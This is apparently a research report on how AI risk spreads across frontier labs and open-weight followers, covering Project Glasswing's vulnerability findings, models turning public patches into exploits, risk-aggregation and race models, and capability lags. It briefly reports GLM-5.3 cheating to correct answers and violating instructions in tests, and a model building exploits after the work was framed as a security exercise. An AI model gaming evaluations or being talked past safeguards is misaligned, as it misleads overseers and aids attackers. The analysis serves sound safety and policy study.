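Glasswing found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. In October, Anthropic reported, based on a survey of some partners, that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

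Progress was slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Outsiders disagree about how the effort has gone since then. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws listed 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since early September, it had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic.

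Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found the criticism partly unfair. Maintainers had published fixes for 629 flaws, including many that the ledger did not mark as fixed. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to maintainers, because people must check most findings first and too few people are available. On these figures, maintainers have fixed about one reported flaw in eight, which is still a low proportion. The total also excludes any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

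The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, but Cornelißen notes that this covers only the 17% of findings that outside security firms have reviewed. Anthropic (2026) also counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, as true positives. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as not being security flaws. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

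In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, and it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the record hasn't changed. But outsiders cannot yet judge most of the findings.

VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws is hard to interpret because attackers may have ignored the flaws as unimportant, or defenders may have fixed them first, which was the aim. A single search can also miss flaws. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), months after Mozilla had fixed those found with Mythos Preview. A follower's next model might also find flaws that today's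 best models miss.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Fixing a security flaw can help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. This delay is known as the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could exploit it.

Researchers at Epoch AI tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours for each attack on Firefox and only the information that was public when each version came out. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file on the computer of anyone who visited it. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

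A real beginner would have paid more for the first attack. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including the cost of building a realistic offline test environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome without a successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

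No company that hosted GLM-5.3 blocked the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise. Before open-weight models could do such work, an attacker would have needed considerable expertise or special access to a leading lab's model.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update, users must wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to work out how to exploit the flaw then has five days to use it, and longer against people who are slow to install the update. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to move them faster from test versions to the public release. A project like Glasswing makes this more urgent because each fix it produces can show attackers where the flaw is.

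Keeping source code private offers less protection than it used to. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos started from Microsoft's published Windows patches. Mythos produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes. It produced eight distinct working attacks in all, and the slowest took 5.7 hours.

Google's security research team, Project Zero, is increasing the pressure on software makers to fix flaws faster. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the limit will fall to 30 days in 2028. A deadline makes a report harder for a company to ignore, but if the company misses it, attackers can read about the flaw while users are still exposed.

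### Hospitals, hasty patches and biology

Critics doubt that society can adapt quickly enough. According to Digital Today, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and exploited one in Marimo, a programming tool, in under ten hours. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment that it cannot switch off for even an afternoon. Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that the victims haven't patched, as Axios notes, so more patches will not protect organisations that cannot install them.

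Supporters of adaptation can reply that many defences help even when a patch arrives late. Anthropic, for example, recommends stricter default settings, logins that need more than a password, and thorough logs. Backup power and paper procedures can keep a hospital running after an attack succeeds. These changes take time too, but a hospital can start on them before anybody knows which flaw the attackers will use. The reply is convincing up to a point, but a hospital with neither the money nor the staff can't begin these changes.

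Rushing out patches is risky, and security teams test them because a bad one can crash the system it was meant to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update to security software from CrowdStrike, later a Glasswing partner, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The Hacker News points out that AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws.

Organisations can reduce this danger by testing a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere, and by first fixing the flaws that attackers can reach most easily. Both take judgement, and testing takes time. A browser maker might finish testing within days, whereas the operator of a water plant might reasonably decide that an untested patch is riskier than the flaw.

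The objection is strongest for biology. Toner's possible defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing a universal flu vaccine or antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Governments could buy masks within a few months, but a universal vaccine still requires research with no set end date and is unlikely to be ready in the months before followers catch up.

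One reply is to start preparing before the dangerous capability exists, which is why Toner values early forecasts. Another is to rely more on avoidance. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs physical materials as well as instructions, so a DNA company that checks its orders can stop some people even if they got instructions from an AI model. This works only if nearly every supplier checks orders, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't.

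Toner, who disclaims expertise in either field, accepts that adaptation might fail. The buffer could be too short, or somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If AI advanced fast enough to create several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, Toner would be pessimistic about society's chances.

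### Who pays

Companies will often pay to protect their own products. In three weeks between late April and late May 2026, users of an Anthropic tool for scanning business software patched over 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. But volunteers who maintain free software have no customers to charge, even when thousands of businesses depend on their work. A DNA company that screens its orders also pays the whole cost of a safeguard that benefits everyone.

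Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Together these come to at most $104 million, which equals less than two hours of losses from cybercrime, which Anthropic thinks might be around $500 billion a year.

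The money is also poorly divided. Credits mostly pay for finding flaws and writing fixes with AI, but the shortage is of people to check and install the fixes. If the $4 million all went to skilled labour at $150 an hour, it would buy about 27,000 hours, or a little over five hours for each of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported to maintainers.

Anthropic has since begun working in other areas. In October it launched a programme with 11 firms to bring Claude to the people who defend industrial systems, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Its scanning service for open-source projects, launched the same week, sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who opt in, so they get warnings sooner but have to do more of the checking themselves.

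Bernardi and colleagues cite the US government research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. The researchers want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund adaptation on a larger scale, through existing or new institutions, but do not say how much it would cost. For comparison, they cite an OECD estimate that 27% of the world's climate finance goes to adapting to climate change, with most of the rest spent on limiting it.

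## How risk adds up across many developers

Leading labs, followers and society's defences all draw on the same safety money. Safety effort matches risk when the last dollar lowers total risk by the same amount in every place that gets money, and a dollar spent anywhere else would lower it by no more. If a dollar would lower total risk more at a follower than at a leading lab, moving it there reduces risk at no extra cost. With *R* for total risk and *sᵢ* for spending in place *i*, this means ∂*R*/∂*sᵢ* is equal across all the places that get money.

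The earlier invented example fails this test. Each $100 million halves a developer's own risk, so the next dollar removes risk in proportion to what is left. After the leader spends $300 million, its risk is 0.25% and each follower's is 0.5%, so the next dollar would remove twice as much risk at a follower. The best division of the $300 million would be about $209 million for the leader and $9 million for each of the ten followers, which would leave every developer's risk at 0.47%.

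But that division lowers the total only from 5.25% to 5.16%. In this example, the lack of money is a bigger problem than how it is divided. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a follower's next dollar would prevent about $35 of expected loss. The eleven developers would together have to spend about $5.8 billion a year before the last dollar prevented only a dollar of expected loss.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

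The example adds up the developers' risks, but efforts to prevent harm can combine in other ways. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares three rules for public goods. The outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts under the sum rule, on the smallest effort under the weakest-link rule, and on the largest under the best-shot rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) illustrates these rules with a city under attack, whose safety might depend on the strength of one wall that many people build together, on the lowest point of that wall, or on the highest of several walls.

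The rules also affect how much effort self-interested parties make. Varian finds that under the sum and best-shot rules, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort, and the others rely on it. The $500 billion leader was in this position when it paid for safety and the followers paid nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party, so everyone settles at the level that suits the party with the lowest ratio. Adding more parties with different costs makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group probably includes both a party with a higher ratio and one with a lower ratio.

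Hirshleifer was more hopeful about weakest-link problems, where people cannot rely on others to do the work for them. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), players did free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This result is encouraging only if the parties have similar amounts to lose, which is not true of AI developers.

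The sum rule, under which each careless developer adds some victims, fits everyday accidents well. It fits frauds and fake sexual images less well because criminals can switch models, a possibility that *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes in its analysis of open-weight releases. Suppose 1,100 criminals are spread evenly over eleven models. Whenever a developer blocks its criminal users, a fifth of them give up and the rest spread out over the models that are still open. After ten developers have done this, 374 criminals have given up and the other 726 are using the last model, whose developer can then stop them all. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls cases between the sum and the weakest link "weaker link".

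Publishing the weights of a model with a catastrophic capability is the clearest weakest-link case, because nobody can recall them. If ten developers hold back and an eleventh publishes, everybody has the capability. The fit is imperfect even here, because only developers whose models have passed the dangerous level count as links, and society's defences still work after the release.

What the law should do also depends on which rule applies. When efforts add up, Varian finds that it is enough to fine whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. When safety depends on the weakest link, making people pay for the damage they cause does not generally produce the right amount of care, so a court has to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls short of it. For AI, that would mean a minimum standard for every developer past the dangerous level, including those too small to pay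 for a catastrophe.

A research breakthrough that everyone can use follows the best-shot rule. If one lab finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, a second lab that finds it a year later adds little. But the method protects people only from the models of developers that adopt it, so adoption follows one of the other two rules. Research money should go to whoever is most likely to succeed, while money for adoption may do the most good at the developer least likely to adopt the method on its own.

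Loss of control may fit none of the three. If only the most capable system can escape, the risk depends on how careful its developer is, and that developer could be the most careful in the industry or the least.

### Independent chances

If each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

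If each developer carries a yearly risk of *p* = 1%, the combined risk for the year is 4.9% with five developers and 39.5% with fifty. Five developers over ten years also have a combined risk of 39.5%, because extra years add risk in the same way as extra developers. Each of the fifty developers would have to cut its yearly risk to 0.1% for the group to be as safe as the original five.

The formula overstates the danger when developers tend to fail together. Products built on one model can share its flaws, and so might followers that distil from the same teacher model. If half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all fifty share, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. If the whole 1% comes from that flaw, the chance is 1%.

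The shared flaw doesn't lower the average number of disasters, which stays at about one every two years in all three cases. Disasters happen on fewer occasions, but they can hit up to fifty developers at once. A hospital's backup supplier could therefore fail at the same time as its main one.

Criminals' ability to switch models also breaks the assumption of independence. If they can already use an unprotected model, an equally capable fiftieth one may add far less than 1% to the risk. The formula is better suited to estimating the chance that somebody will be the first to publish a dangerous capability.

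### The unilateralist's curse

That chance can be high even if every developer is trying to do the right thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member takes the step if they estimate that it would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

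Suppose publishing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1, and developers' estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publication would do good. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with eleven it is 85%.

A pause that needs every developer's cooperation has the same problem in reverse, because the developer most sceptical of the pause can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the UN Security Council.

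They suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence. Each could also ask what would probably be true if all the others had decided against publishing, and demand a larger apparent benefit before going ahead. Or they could vote. With five developers and the same assumptions as above, a majority vote cuts the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 3%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

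*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support deferring to the group so much, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record is unclear. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. They also say the problem is worse when a step is irreversible, which is true of publishing weights.

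The 16% figure assumes that developers care only about the common good and make independent mistakes. The chance to profit from a release would raise the figure. But if all eleven developers relied on the same outside test, they would mostly be right or wrong together, and the group would be little more likely to go wrong than one developer alone.

### Spillover and the leader's share of the risk

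Suppose the leader in the invented example doubles its safety budget. Let *L* be the leader's risk before any safety work, *F* the followers' combined risk, *s* the leader's spending in millions of dollars, and σ the spillover. If the followers spend nothing themselves, total risk is roughly:

*L* × 2^(−*s*/100) + *F* × 2^(−σ*s*/100)

| Leader's initial risk | Each follower's initial risk | Spillover | Total at $300 million | Total at $600 million | Reduction |
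|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | None | 5.25% | 5.03% | 4% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 10% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 23% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 25% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 44% |
| 20% | 0.05% | None | 3.0% | 0.8% | 73% |

The same $300 million removes almost none of the risk in the top row and nearly three-quarters of it in the bottom row. Without spillover, the leader can remove at most its own share of the remaining risk, which is 5% in the top row and 83% in the bottom row. The top row roughly matches the view of people who worry mainly about misuse at a fixed level of capability, and the bottom row matches the view of people who think only the strongest systems can escape control.

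Even a small spillover makes a large difference, because one piece of research can help all ten followers at once. With a 10% spillover, an extra $300 million at the leader is worth $30 million to each follower, the same as dividing the money equally among them. It also lowers the leader's own risk, so the leader is the better place for the money once spillover exceeds about 7%. That break-even point falls as the number of followers grows. These percentages count only the safety work that followers use, which may be a small part of what the leader publishes.

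### When capability and the number of developers grow

Suppose that as models improve over two years, every developer's initial risk quadruples and the number of followers rises from ten to twenty. If the followers do no safety work, their risks then add up to 40%. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is 33%.

Each follower has to halve its risk three times to get the sum back down to 5%. That costs each one $300 million a year, or $6 billion for all twenty, up from nothing two years earlier. In general, each follower has to add $100 million to its yearly budget whenever the product of the number of followers and their initial risk doubles. New followers have to start by spending as much as the others already do, so the combined budget must grow faster than any single follower's.

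Suppose instead that the followers still spend nothing, but the leader's safety budget grows as fast as its models, quadrupling to $1.2 billion. Without spillover, this spending does not reduce the followers' 40% risk. With a 25% spillover, total risk still rises from 3.2% to 5%. If the number of followers had stayed at ten, it would have fallen to 2.5%. To hold total risk at 3.2% with twenty followers, the leader would need to spend about $1.5 billion. A safety budget that grows as fast as the leader's models can therefore be enough when the number of followers is fixed but too small when it grows.

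The example is probably too kind to everyone, because it assumes that each halving costs the same. Developers usually do the easy work first.

### What race models add

Researchers use race models to explain how much safety competing developers choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how safe the losing teams were. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

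If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is zero if μ is at least *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With more rivals it is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to harm it. If every team knows every other team's capability, the chances rise to 67%, 83% and 91%.

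Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. More teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

In later models, teams differ in how careful they are. In *To regulate or not* (2019), some teams always develop safely and others never do. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

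*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out will suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can improve safety.

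*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that share the danger from one another's systems and compete for a commercial prize. Each lab uses 5% of its computing for safety and chooses how much to devote to making its models more capable. When the labs race, they put 50% into capability and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate. A rule that binds all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly cuts the chance to 6%.

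If only one lab adopts that pace, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they might speed up instead if the prize is small enough. Devoting more computing to safety also reduces the risk less than one might expect. If all three labs raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they put 75% of their computing into capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

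Gan also concludes that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, however, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The calculation also leaves out misuse, which wider access to capability might increase.

Other models differ on whether a larger danger makes competitors more careful. Tan finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that it does not. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each compares going first with letting the other go first. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and that either outcome is possible in between. Their firms can watch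 each other and change speed at any time, so one that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too. Tan's players are already in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, and neither can make the world safer by waiting. If holding back made a catastrophe less likely, the harm would no longer cancel out.

The models also differ on the effect of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Their result seems more relevant to labs that release AI models every few months and respond to each other than to a one-time race.

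None of these models can show whether the leader or the followers account for most of the risk, because each assumes an answer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk depends only on the winner's safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends only on the more capable firm's position, so a follower that catches up adds no danger. Gan adds up the danger from every lab but treats the labs as identical in the main calculations.

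They also leave out much of what makes followers different. Fudenberg and Koh assume safety improves at a fixed rate that neither firm can change, and Gan fixes how much each lab spends on it. Neither model includes criminals who pick the least protected model, or strangers who modify published weights. The invented example depends on each developer's initial risk and the cost of halving it, which nobody has measured. It also uses a single figure for spillover, even though a follower can copy a published training method but would have to hire its own team to watch for misuse.

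## How far behind the followers are and whether the delay will last

If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the capability lag determines how long everyone has to prepare before a follower reaches it. By most measurements, the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best closed ones, though on some tests the lag is as long as ten months.

### Overall scores

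The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models were on average three months behind, a gap of about 7 points, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the average lag since January was four months, or 8 points. The extra month is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 (confidence interval 148 to 159), and GPT-5.5 scored 158 (155 to 166).

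Followers that keep their weights private can be closer to the leaders. Meta's Muse Spark, which Meta at first offered only as a service, scored 155 in April, according to the May data. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had passed that score two months earlier.

Raschka measured how far each open-weight model lagged on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when it matched Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed.

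The lag drops whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one, so it is at its smallest when measured on release day. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it in July. If no other open-weight model had beaten it, the lag would have passed six months by early November.

Another analysis, from 2026, covers about 110 results on 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same, with scores usually spaced five percentage points apart. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

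This method counts only gaps that have closed, so if followers find some ability unusually hard, the delay does not enter the average until they master it.

### Hacking scores

AISI reached its estimate of four to seven months by matching open-weight models to older closed ones. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February. In the simulated network attacks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because there were few simulated networks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

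Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on this index was GLM-5.3, which matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag appears longer than AISI's partly because of timing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the comparison as counting back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for about two months. On release, the model would have been roughly four or five months behind.

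AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, gives a similar figure. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, four months before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro and five months before it published the weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models has risen.

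### Why the figures differ

Developers can train for public tests on purpose, or by accident because questions posted online easily end up in training data. This probably explains much of the difference between results on public and private benchmarks. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert writes that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed labs do, because a reputation for keeping up helps them raise money and win users. Lambert also finds closed models more robust in practice than open models with similar scores.

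However, private tests may exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, whose versions sometimes have subtle faults. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score first by luck.

The estimated delay also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a visual reasoning test, based on photos of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September 2026. Estimates for the same model can differ even more. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, just 71 days behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that scores models relative to the best of their era, concludes that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only with this release, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was well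 over a year old.

All these comparisons also leave out the leading labs' unreleased models. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That would give a lab more time to study a dangerous capability. Defenders with early access, such as the partners in Project Glasswing, get some of that extra time, but a hospital that first hears of the capability at a public launch does not.

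### Kimi K3 and the hardest tasks

An average score can hide a complete failure at the most dangerous tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found an example when they tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model received a known flaw and tried to turn it into a working attack, with partial credit for reaching early stages such as crashing the program. At the final stage, the attacker can run any code on the target.

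K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. With only 41 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail them all about one time in twenty.

In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The average understates K3's ability, because K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models finished in six and seven of theirs. At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no active defenders, though, and a real company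 might notice the failed attempts.

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary users cannot do that, so the gap in capability available to a criminal was smaller than the scores suggest.

### Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.3

K3 failed at the final stage, but the next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, did well by its developer's own account. Z.ai reports that only two models beat it at building attacks on real flaws, which would make it nearly as good as the best public models.

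Outside tests confirm that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but they don't confirm that it is so close to the frontier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks by itself, an ability that Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their attacks on Firefox. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

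Z.ai's claim rests on a single benchmark, whereas Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag draws on a broader measure. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but violated instructions in other tasks. Cheating makes a score a less reliable measure of skill, and a model that breaks its instructions is also a concern. These results do not support near-parity in hacking generally, though near-parity in one narrow skill is plausible.

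Moonshot published K3 in July and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Defenders who relied on K3's result of zero out of 41 would have had only a few weeks before a much stronger open-weight model arrived.

### From months to capability

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in capability. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) measures the longest task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a follower is *m* months behind, the leader can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of:

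2^(*m*/3.6)

The best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A follower four months behind would manage tasks of about 12.5 hours, shorter by a factor of 2.2. The table applies the same pace to each measurement.

| Measurement | Date | Lag | Leader's longest task compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 times |
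| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months | 2.2–3.2 times |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months | 4.7–6.9 times |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months | 2.2–3.8 times |
| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | 3.2–3.8 times |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| AISI, simulated networks | December 2026 | 4–5 months | 2.2–2.6 times |

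The last column is only a rough guide, especially for hacking, where skills may improve at a different pace.

If a follower stays the same number of months behind the leader, the gap between them in hours grows as both improve. A follower four months behind is now 14.5 hours short of the leader's 27. If both keep improving at this pace, that gap will double to 29 hours in 3.6 months. The leader's advantage in any direct contest with the follower therefore grows, but the follower still reaches each fixed level of capability four months after the leader.

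### Cost and hardware

Followers' models are often much cheaper to use. AISI compared costs for two pairs of models, using advertised prices and tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In the first pair, a task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the second, it cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one long network attack with either Opus model, somebody could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help only with attacks that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

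The strongest followers charge more. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so closed models can compete on price. A typical test task costs $2.11 with K3.1 Pro and 2.8 times as much with Opus 5.5 (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*). K3.1 Pro is slower, however, and gives longer answers.

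People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer, because the largest open-weight models need servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. At the current pace measured by METR, a year's delay means a tenfold difference in task length, so a model on a home computer might now handle tasks of a little under three hours.

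If the same delay applied to hacking, home computers could run a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview by about April 2027. This is uncertain because Epoch AI measured general performance, and small models may be relatively worse at long attacks. Someone running such a model at home would not need a hosting company, which might notice a crime or keep records that help the police.

### Earlier forecasts

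Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. The 17-benchmark analysis fits that forecast, but AISI's figures show the lag in hacking getting shorter.

Others expected followers to catch up completely. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin plotted the gap on an Artificial Analysis index and predicted that it would close on that date. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The prediction was closer than this suggests, because K3.1 Pro had come within three points of the leader on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes in October, but by December Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

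Extending a trend line has not worked well. Whether the lag lasts depends on how followers catch up and whether anybody can stop them.

### Limits on distillation

If followers catch up mainly by distilling closed models, leading labs could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect the models' answers. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes an apparent test of this. After Kimi K3 came out, American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers released few notable models for more than two months. Some people concluded that the Chinese companies had depended on distillation all along.

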